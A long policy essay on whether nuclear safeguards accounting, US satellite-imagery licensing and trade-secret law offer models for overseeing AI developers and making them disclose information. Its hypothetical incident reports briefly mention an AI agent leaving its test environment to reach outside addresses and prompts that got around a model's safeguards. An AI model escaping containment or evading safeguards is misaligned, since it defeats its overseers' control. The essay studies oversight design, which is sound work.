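Uranium enrichment plants measure their material more precisely, but they handle much more of it. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) uses the IAEA's expected error of 0.2 percent. At one of the smaller of the new large plants, this comes to 79 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, just over one significant quantity. At a plant three times the size, it is 236 kilograms. Both figures are one standard deviation, so the smallest loss that material accounting could reliably detect is 3.29 times as large.

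A gap can also stay unexplained for years. The best-known cases come from plants that state corporations ran, but private plants keep the same kind of books. At a Japanese plutonium fuel factory, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed cabinets where staff handled it, and by 1994 the gap had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator's measurements of the stuck powder had an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity and asked the operator to cut the cabinets open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the gap public, then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment. In late 1996 it announced that the gap was below 10 kilograms.

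According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, a Japanese official said in January 2003 that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, and that the ministry's safeguards office had reported this to the IAEA. Months later Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, attributing the rest to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay. Lyman doubted that anyone could know those amounts so exactly. Still, it was better for the government to report a shortfall it could not fully explain than to report figures that matched.

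The accounts have also revealed a failure that safety equipment missed. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in northern England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium into the building. Several safety indicators were out of order. The safeguards accountants gave the first warning in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, although the operator had claimed four years earlier that its near-real-time accounting was "fully operational".

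Lyman, a critic of the industry, concludes that plants like these should not run without much better assurance that inspectors would detect a diversion. In the existing system's favour, the IAEA doesn't rely only on accounting for material, and a thief would also have to get past seals, cameras and inspectors. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy along with any figure for unaccounted material, so a government that reads its findings knows how reliable the figure is.

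### Looking for what nobody declared

Nuclear material accounts cover only what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a secret nuclear weapons programme that the inspectors had not found. According to the IAEA, events in North Korea also exposed this weakness. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). States that accept a protocol based on it report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. They also grant "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places outside the ordinary accounting system, usually at 24 hours' notice.

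The wider duties reach companies that never handle enriched uranium, such as a machine shop making centrifuge parts. Many of them have secrets to protect, and they can use managed access, as chemical plants do. Under Article 7 of the Model Protocol, a state can ask for special arrangements to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information". The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to provide credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A company might cover a machine or turn off a screen while inspectors swab nearby surfaces for traces of uranium.

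INFCIRC/153 already required the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". With narrow exceptions, the IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, company or person. These rules are stricter than those of the chemical weapons system, in which a member state can ask for some of the declared information about another country's plants. Other governments receive the IAEA's conclusion about a country but rarely the figures behind it.

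### Euratom's power over companies

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has run its own inspections since before the NPT existed. Its 1957 founding treaty gives the European Commission direct authority over nuclear companies, and Commission regulations bind companies in member states without new national law. A 2005 regulation required companies to send their monthly reports to the Commission within 15 days of the end of the month, leaving the Commission about two weeks to check them before the IAEA's deadline.

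Commission inspectors may enter a plant at any time, and if a company refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order. It can also warn the company, withdraw its nuclear material, or put it under outside managers for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside managers after enriched uranium had gone from its plant to the United States without proper records.

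Euratom also formally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil plants, whichever company bought it. This makes little difference in everyday business, because Article 87 of the treaty gives companies an unlimited right to use and consume material they have obtained properly. Ownership isn't essential to enforcement either. Enforcement relies mainly on the right to inspect and the power to punish, and the Commission can withdraw natural uranium from a company that breaks the rules even though Euratom does not own natural uranium.

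When Britain left Euratom, it had to take over Euratom's safeguards tasks. According to the IAEA, Britain's own protocol with the agency came into force at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, the moment the Euratom one ended. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now runs the national accounting system for nuclear material. Britain must forward companies' reports and also provide assurance that their accounting works properly.

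### Licences in the United States and Japan

The US government once owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, but companies still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold the material. Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations adds duties that support inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A licensed company must supply design information, keep records, report changes in stock and admit inspectors when the IAEA selects its plant. If a company refuses, the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence, and the company can't run the plant without the licence.

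As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept inspections. It offered them because countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that the NPT would burden their nuclear industries and spare American competitors. The chemical companies wanted their rivals inspected for much the same reason. Under the voluntary offer agreement, in force since 1980, the IAEA may choose which plants to inspect from a list of American civil plants that leaves out any with direct national security significance.

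The IAEA visits few of the American plants that are open to its inspectors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the agency's conclusion for 2024 about the five nuclear-weapon states covered only "selected facilities". Although American companies must admit inspectors, some may never be inspected.

The Additional Protocol required more legislation because it covers businesses that have no NRC licence. Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006, and the protocol came into force in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it. The government thereby avoided the mistake it made with the chemical weapons treaty, which it joined before it had any law to make companies report. Uranium mines, for example, now report to the Commerce Department's BIS, and their first reports covered their status in 2008.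 Under BIS rules, an owner can still refuse to admit IAEA inspectors, even after helping to prepare special arrangements for the site. The government then has to seek a warrant.

Japan has no nuclear weapons, so safeguards cover its entire nuclear industry, much of which belongs to private electricity companies and their subsidiaries. A 1957 law requires a company to get government permission for each kind of nuclear business, and the regulator must also approve the company's rules for accounting for nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulation Authority has run the national safeguards system since 2013. A non-profit organisation, the Nuclear Material Control Center, processes reports and carries out many of the inspections for it.

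Companies that build new plants in Japan negotiate with inspectors long before opening. Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA learned at Rokkasho the value of getting involved while the plant was still being designed. Under the older rules, it might hear about a new plant only six months before opening and have to add its equipment afterwards. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, recommends planning for inspectors from the earliest stage of design to avoid expensive refits.

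All three systems give the government some power over the company before an inspector arrives. Euratom turns an international promise into a company's duty most directly, since it doesn't need a parliament to act each time. The American system can bind licensed plants just as firmly, but for everyone else it depends on Congress.

### Inspecting a machine without seeing it

Gas centrifuges raise the hardest secrecy problem in safeguards. These tall, fast-spinning cylinders separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium, and an enrichment plant connects many of them into groups called cascades. The same type of machine can make reactor fuel or, with different piping or more passes, uranium for a bomb, so a visitor who learns how to build one learns something about making weapons. Governments therefore want to keep the design secret, and companies usually agree because they also want to hide it from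 competitors.

Inspectors at first tried to work from outside the cascade halls, measuring the uranium that entered and left. From there, they could not tell whether someone had changed the pipes to make highly enriched uranium. In an interview for PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalled sending an inspector to the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, which refused to let him in. Around 1980 the IAEA still had no definitive procedures for such plants.

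The six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980, and the IAEA and Euratom also took part. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were partners in Urenco, which ran the Almelo plant, but found it hard to agree among themselves. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for the plant.

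The project concluded on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the halls, counting and measuring cylinders, but could also enter the halls a limited number of times a year without advance warning. The operator had to let them in within two hours of a request, which was enough time to cover sensitive equipment but hardly enough to rebuild the piping and hide the evidence. Inside, they could follow an agreed route, look around, and measure the gas in the pipes to confirm that its enrichment was below 20 percent. Menzel's report for the project, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, called this kind of limited access the best solution for commercial plants in NPT states.

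The compromise worked because inspectors only needed to know what was in the pipes. A radiation detector could measure that without revealing how fast the machines spun or what the rotors were made of. But the detectors had practical problems. Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* reports that many of the experts at the meeting, which Urenco organised, found one of the detectors cumbersome for the little information it gave, and that the one in Britain had become unreliable and gone out of use in 2008.

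The 1983 approach covered highly enriched uranium and theft of declared material, but not undeclared uranium that a company might run through the plant and leave out of its records of both what came in and what went out. Boyer and colleagues describe how the company could send the product to a secret plant for further enrichment. The IAEA responded with random inspections and a system known as the mailbox. The operator regularly files declarations in a secure computer or box before knowing when inspectors will come, and keeps the declared cylinders on site for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare the cylinders with the declarations, which the operator can no longer change.

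In 2004, Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges that its navy had developed. Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil, the state-controlled company that ran the plant, put panels around the centrifuges and would not let IAEA inspectors see them. The government said it was protecting Brazilian technology. Some outside experts suspected it was hiding parts based on a foreign design, and worried that Iran would demand the same privacy.

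After months of argument and a visit by inspectors in October, the two sides reached an agreement that November. The centrifuges stayed covered, but inspectors would see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. INFCIRC/153 already allowed something similar. Under it, a state can ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, and inspectors measure what goes in and out of that area. Years later, Boyer and colleagues still listed Brazil's approach as different from the usual one.

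The Resende settlement is sound as long as the inspectors can see every pipe that leaves the covered space. If a hidden pipe leads elsewhere, measuring the others proves little. An agency that Brazil shares with Argentina, its former nuclear rival, also sends inspectors, so Argentina's confidence does not depend on the IAEA alone.

Operators still worry about inspection. At the Urenco meeting, some participants complained that the IAEA's staff, unlike Euratom's, had no security clearance from the country where they were working. Many opposed automatically sending plant data to the IAEA in Vienna. Others pointed out that about three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in nuclear-weapon states and mostly outside international inspection, which they thought unfair to the companies that were inspected.

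### Could an AI developer keep accounts like these?

A nuclear company needs permission to open a plant, so a government can make disclosure a condition of that permission. In the United States, an AI developer needs no comparable licence to train a frontier model. Its data centres are already running, and adding inspection equipment to them would be the kind of refit that Idaho National Laboratory advises against. New data centres offer a better opportunity, because governments could agree on monitoring equipment before anyone builds them.

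The balance formula can detect stolen uranium because a plant that loses a kilogram has a kilogram less. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the developer's copy unchanged, so counting the weights cannot reveal the theft.

Computing power is closer to uranium, because a chip can't spend the same hour on two tasks. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a government could compare this total with the hours the company logged for training, customers, repairs and idle time. But a 1 percent error would leave 8.8 million chip-hours unexplained, as much as 1,000 chips running all year. Governments have not agreed on whether a gap of this size would matter, and the answer would change as developers learned to train capable models with less computing, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

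The mailbox would be easier to copy. A developer could file its incident and computing logs every day in a sealed form it couldn't later alter, and inspectors could open a random sample. Most of the logs would never leave the company. The company could still write a false log, as the operator of an enrichment plant could file a false declaration, but it would have to do so before it knew which day the inspectors would choose.

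Nuclear safeguards are useful to other states mainly because the IAEA measures the material itself. Japan's neighbours therefore don't have to rely on what Japan or the plant's operator tells them about the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. If the United States told China about an AI incident, no international inspector would have checked the statement. A US testing institute could not fully fill that gap, because Beijing would see it as part of the government making the claim.

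The United States and China are poor examples of international nuclear inspection. Both are nuclear-weapon states that chose which civil plants to offer for inspection, and neither has ever had to open its whole nuclear industry to the IAEA. Applying the full system to AI companies would require each country to accept more outside inspection than it has accepted for its nuclear plants.

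## Commercial satellite imagery companies and their licences

Private satellites photograph countries that have never agreed to an inspection. Anyone who can pay for the pictures can look at a missile base or an enrichment plant and compare what is there with what the government claims. For most of the Cold War, only a few governments had pictures sharp enough for this, and they kept them secret. Until September 1992, the United States did not admit the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites.

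In 1992 Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which set the terms on which private companies could photograph the Earth from orbit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issued the licences. No private company had such a satellite at the time. The first sharp commercial pictures came from Ikonos, which the American company Space Imaging launched in 1999, and they showed objects about a metre across. By 2020 there were 73 American licences in force, and more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

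The United States needed some kind of licence in any case, because Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their private companies' activities in space and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those activities. This responsibility is stricter than under the ordinary rules on state responsibility, so a government has good reason to find out what a satellite can do before launch.

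### Conditions that follow the market

The current licence conditions are in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Every licence holder must report a serious malfunction or security threat within seven days, certify by 15 October each year that the facts in its licence are still true, and let officials examine any part of the system at 48 hours' notice.

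Earlier licences were much stricter. Government agencies settled the conditions among themselves, in private, and the limits on what a company could photograph or sell were usually permanent. NOAA thought this approach had worked while American companies were often the only source of such images, but that it no longer worked by 2020. American licences barred companies from selling radar images sharper than half a metre, while foreign competitors sold them at a resolution of 24 centimetres. NOAA also conceded that strict American rules had arguably driven some operators to set up abroad.

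In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites by how much danger they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would end up in the high-risk group. The final rule, published in May 2020, sorts them by what imagery other suppliers already sell.

| Tier | Who else sells similar data | Must the company obey an order to stop? | Other conditions |
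|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | No | Only those that apply to every licence |
| 2 | Only other US licence holders | Yes | Owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions that normally last a year and can run to three |

If an American company plans a radar satellite with a resolution of 10 centimetres and nobody sells anything like it, the satellite goes into Tier 3, and the Defense and State Departments can ask for special limits. Once another American company offers the same product, the satellite belongs in Tier 2. Once a foreign company does, it belongs in Tier 1, and the government can no longer order a halt. Two products count as the same if a customer would accept one as a substitute for the other, so a small difference in sharpness need not matter.

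NOAA reasoned that an order to American companies achieves little if a foreign company can soon sell the same picture. Temporary conditions on new technology were meant to give the armed forces time to adapt, for example by hiding things better. The Commerce Department also pointed out that the new rules stop the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence.

### Keeping pictures off the market

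If the secretary of defense or the secretary of state decides it is necessary, the Commerce Department can order a company to stop collecting or distributing certain images for a time. This power is known as shutter control, and the order is officially called a "limited-operations directive". Companies in Tiers 2 and 3 must be able to comply at any moment. They must keep a contact person on call, be able to encrypt their transmissions, and give officials immediate access during an order.

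By May 2026 the US government had never formally used its shutter control power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Journalists have still objected to the power because the government could use it to block satellite images of a war that newspapers were trying to cover. The US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to stop a newspaper from publishing, but a shutter control order goes to a satellite operator, so a newspaper would struggle to challenge it in court. Some years ago, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quoted a critic who complained that there was "no way of knowing how the government is influencing what the satellite companies do".

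The limit on images of Israel, by contrast, is always in force. Congress required it in 1996, and it applies to companies in every tier. They may not distribute images of Israel sharper than those the Commerce Department has found to be available from commercial sources. For more than two decades the department set the limit at two metres per pixel, which makes a car about two pixels long. In 2020, after researchers had pointed out that foreign companies were selling sharper images, the department changed the limit to 40 centimetres, which makes a car about eleven pixels long.

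In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all of the Ikonos satellite's imaging time over the country. Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph it at high resolution, so the purchase kept such images from other buyers, as a government order would have. The Pentagon did not have to show that the images posed a threat, and the satellite's operator, Space Imaging, was paid. Critics called this "checkbook shutter control". A government could hardly do the same today, since it would have to pay every company with a suitable satellite, including foreign companies with no reason to sell to it.

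Governments still buy exclusive capacity for their own use. In September 2026 Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, announced that the German interior ministry would get the exclusive right to direct some of its satellite capacity, under a contract worth up to €25 million over five years. Germany wants the pictures for its civil agencies, and there is no sign that it wants to keep them from anyone else.

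A government can also cut off another state's access to images that the government has bought. The United States had been giving Ukraine access to unclassified commercial images it had paid for, but suspended that access for a time in March 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. This required no power over the satellite companies. CJR reports that afterwards companies such as Vantor, an American firm formerly called Maxar, saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imagery systems.

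Companies have also withheld images without a government order or purchase. Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (November 2023) reported that Planet and some competitors had begun to restrict images of Gaza after The New York Times used them to report on Israeli tank positions. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit distribution of images of its territory.

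### The blackout during the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. In the first days, reporters used commercial satellite images to check both sides' claims. CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. Several news organisations used such images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

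On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Less than a week later it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said no government had required the change. "It is Planet's decision," the spokesperson said, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

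On 4 April Planet gave its customers a different explanation, writing that the US government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" of the region. Planet would hold back images taken since 9 March and release others case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. The Jerusalem Post reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended.

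Vantor was also restricting images, but it said the US government had not contacted it (Al-Monitor, 2026). The company cited its own long-standing policy for times of conflict, and CBS News noted that it had restricted pictures of American bases for years. In December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that described the companies as responding to requests from the US government, their main customer. The Pentagon would not say whether it had made a request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that the government asked Planet, which mentioned the request in writing, but much less sure that it asked Vantor.

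Neither company said its licence obliged it to withhold anything. A formal order would not have bound Tier 1 satellites, and the 2020 rules would have required it to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. Requests have no such limits, and this one covered a region from the Gulf to Gaza for months. Companies that depend on federal contracts may find such a request hard to refuse.

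Planet said it restricted the pictures because Iran might use them to target American and allied forces and civilians. That fear is reasonable for ships and troops that stay in one place for a few days, but Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem, and he doubted that an indefinite one was needed. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from American companies. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, suspected that the restriction affected the American public more than the battlefield. In the Space.com article *'It probably will start a precedent'*, she noted that nobody seemed to have withheld pictures of so large a region before.

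Around the beginning of July, Planet released about 250,000 images taken since March of nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. The images showed wrecked hangars, shipyards and missile stores, and an analyst at the defence publisher Janes thought the damage was consistent with American and Israeli accounts of the campaign. Segye Ilbo's *이란, 美공습에 군사·핵시설 수십곳 잿더미…위성사진 포착* reported that limits stayed in place for most of the region, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. The public could therefore see the damage to Iran's forces before it could see recent images of much of the rest of the war.

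Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Gaza and southern Lebanon remained in place at the end of November, although images of those places help people assess harm to civilians. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Contracts would let the government impose restrictions despite the 2020 ban on adding conditions to existing licences.

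### Looking elsewhere

Many of Planet's customers found other suppliers. Airbus, the European aerospace company, charged a few hundred dollars for a single sharp image. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, offered coarser images for free, and reporters used them to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal.

Iran released pictures to advertise its strikes on American bases. Washington Post reporters compared them with older images from the American company Planet and recent European ones to check that the damage was not faked. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. Iran had reason to exaggerate, but its pictures were useful because reporters could check them against other images. A blackout that began before the war would have made this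 much harder, because the check relied on older American images.

The United States has also tried to restrict some foreign suppliers. In May it imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for providing satellite imagery to Iran. In July the European Union delayed the release of Copernicus images of the Gulf of Oman at American request, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). The research group Bellingcat later found delays of about 24 hours for Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank. On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that it restricted some images but did not name the places.

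A day's delay is far milder than Planet's blackout, but neither measure has cut off Chinese imagery. NEWSru.co.il reported that Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same areas. The events of 2026 therefore support much of NOAA's argument from 2020. The American limits made the war harder for the public to follow and probably did less to hinder Iran, which had its own images.

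### Could a licence make a company disclose?

Commercial satellite imagery made governments more transparent to one another, though none of them had promised to be. Companies sold pictures of Chinese detention camps and Iranian nuclear sites because customers wanted them. In early March 2026 Susanne Hake, a senior executive at Vantor, wrote that when imagery is widely available "it becomes much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days Vantor stopped its occasional releases of Gulf pictures to the press, and nothing in its licence required it to continue them.

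American satellite licences already require one kind of disclosure. If any government asks for pictures of its own territory, the company must offer them without delay and on reasonable terms, unless the law or another licence condition forbids it. This duty reflects principles on remote sensing that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1986. Sanctions would presumably stop Iran from getting pictures this way. But a voluntary promise to the Pentagon is neither a law nor a licence condition, so a Gulf government that asked Planet for pictures of its own coast during the blackout would seem to have had a good claim to them.

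This duty gives a state the right to ask for pictures of its own territory, but a state that wants reassurance about a rival needs pictures of the rival. China, for example, has no right under this duty to pictures of American bases. The Commerce Department could in principle write a broader duty to sell, but it would then have to decide what to do in a war, when the pictures could help an enemy aim its weapons.

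Enforcing a duty to disclose is also harder than enforcing a ban. An official who bans sales of pictures of Kuwait can check the company's catalogue for them, but one who orders a company to hand over everything relevant has to know what it has. This is manageable with satellites, because the licence records each satellite's orbit and what its camera can do. An AI developer's failed tests and incident logs follow no timetable, and nobody outside the company may know they exist. The developer also has no commercial reason to sell them, whereas satellite companies sell their pictures. The seven-day reports of malfunctions and the inspections at 48 hours' notice are closer to what an AI regulator would need, but the United States has no comparable licence for training a model, and its chip export controls serve another purpose.

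Foreign competition weakens restrictions on what companies may release more than it weakens requirements to disclose. An American restriction on selling a picture fails if a Chinese company sells the same picture, but an American AI developer's report of its own incident is still useful to the Chinese government even if a Chinese developer hides one. Part 960 is consistent with this. An American satellite that foreign competitors have matched is no longer subject to orders to stop, but its operator must still report malfunctions, admit inspectors and offer other governments pictures of their own territory.

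A duty to disclose burdens a company, and a developer with a close foreign rival will ask to be released from it. If the United States made AI disclosure depend on what foreign competitors offer, as Part 960 does for shutter control, the duty would end as soon as a Chinese developer matched the American model. Each government would then have more reason than before to want to know what the other's companies were doing.

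## Trade secrets and the sharing of company data with other states

Trade secret law seriously constrains a government that wants to show an AI developer's test results or training records to another state. The law treats obtaining, using and sharing a company's data as separate acts, so a government can have the right to demand a record without having the right to send it abroad.

### Obtaining, using and passing on

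Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement (the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights) is the nearest thing to a worldwide rule on trade secrets. It binds the members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States and China. Members must let companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A regulator that demands a record under a statute is not acting in such a manner, so Article 39 leaves governments free to obtain company data. The main US trade secrets statute also exempts lawful government activity.

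Under Article 39, a state that requires unpublished test data before it approves a new medicine or farm chemical must protect the data from unfair commercial use. It must also keep the data confidential, unless it has taken steps to prevent unfair use or disclosure is necessary to protect the public. The rule covers no other products, so it does not apply to an AI developer's safety tests. If an agency used one developer's results to help a competitor, the first developer would have to rely on national law.

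The main American rule on passing on company data is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18 of the US Code. The Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets, or information about its processes or operations, without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, plus loss of the job. Prosecutions are rare, but in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a company can ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release its data, and that a release in breach of section 1905 is unlawful.

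Section 1905 has no general exception for disclosures to foreign governments. Congress expressly permitted such transfers for data from chemical plants. The fact sheet that announced the US–China channel is not a statute, so an official who sent a developer's secrets through the channel would need some other authority. The government might point to the president's power over foreign affairs, but if a court disagreed, the official would face the charge under section 1905.

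The Freedom of Information Act covers requests from the public. Its fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, information has generally counted as confidential if the company actually keeps it private and the government has assured the company of its privacy. Although the exemption only permits the agency to withhold such information, Section 1905 requires it to.

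### Monsanto's three periods

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court decided when a government takes a company's property by disclosing its trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation for such a taking. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. It objected when a new law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use the data to judge competitors' applications and disclose some of the data to the public.

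The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed them over. The pesticide law had changed twice, so secret studies filed in 1971, 1975 and 1980 would each have come under a different version of it.

| Study filed | What the pesticide law promised at the time | Is disclosure a taking? |
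|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Nothing. It did not mention disclosure | No |
| 1975 | Secrecy for data that the company had marked as trade secrets (22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978) | Yes, unless the company receives enough compensation |
| 1980 | Only limited protection. It set out what the EPA could use and publish | No |

Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act had protected its data. The Court disagreed because the Act forbids only unauthorised disclosure and does not stop Congress from authorising disclosure later. Pesticides had long been a matter of public concern, so a company in that business should have foreseen that Congress might one day want safety data published.

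Even the 1975 study did not give Monsanto a right to stop the EPA, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property as long as it pays. Competitors who relied on Monsanto's data had to pay for it, and Monsanto could claim any shortfall from the government.

Suppose an AI developer gives a federal testing office results showing how often its model helped testers break into a network and which prompts got around its safeguards. If the office promised secrecy and then sent the results to the Chinese government, the developer could claim the value it had lost, as Monsanto could for its 1975 study. If a statute already allowed the office to share such results with foreign governments when the developer submitted them, the developer would have little to claim, as with the 1980 study.

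If the government had not promised to keep the data confidential, the outcome is harder to predict. Monsanto lost on its oldest data partly because its industry had long been regulated. Frontier AI developers have worked under few specific rules, so a court might accept that they expected more confidentiality.

The 1980 study was also part of an exchange, in which Monsanto got permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data. An American AI developer doesn't need permission to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a benefit that the government can trade for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. Test results on a model's dangerous abilities fit that description fairly well, but a list of its training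 datasets fits much less well.

### xAI's suit against California

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a summary of their training data on their own websites. Other governments can read these summaries there, so California does not have to pass the information on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the 12 topics that the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them.

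Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued three days before AB 2013 took effect. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of the company's datasets and in its cleaning methods. xAI argued that competitors who learned the sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. It also argued that the law is a taking because it removes the right to keep others out, which is the whole point of owning a secret. The company's second ground for calling the law a taking was that it upsets reasonable expectations, since xAI began investing in early 2023 and the bill did not appear until January 2024.

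On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it went on. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the property claim too general, because xAI had not said that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". Courts often let litigants file sensitive details under seal, so a company can often support such a claim without making those details public.

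The company's other main argument is about speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply one of three tests:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a rule that fits it closely. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
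- The most lenient test covers factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, as long as the duty is not too burdensome.

Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help customers compare products. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win. He left open whether the law requires more disclosure than consumers need.

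He relied on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their prices and costs to the state. Judge Lucy Koh wrote that having to report to a government generally burdens a company's speech less than having to address the public directly. She distinguished the Oregon law from two California laws that had received strict scrutiny because they required companies to give opinions. One made online businesses judge whether their services might harm children, and the other made social media companies report how they defined hate speech.

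An incident report to a federal agency should therefore be easier to defend than AB 2013, provided the form requires facts, such as "The agent left its test environment at 14:10 and reached these three addresses." A form that required an opinion on whether the model threatens democracy would invite the objection that defeated the rules on children's services, even if the answer were kept confidential.

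AB 2013 has reached the Ninth Circuit too. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. The district court has paused its proceedings, and developers still have to publish the required information.

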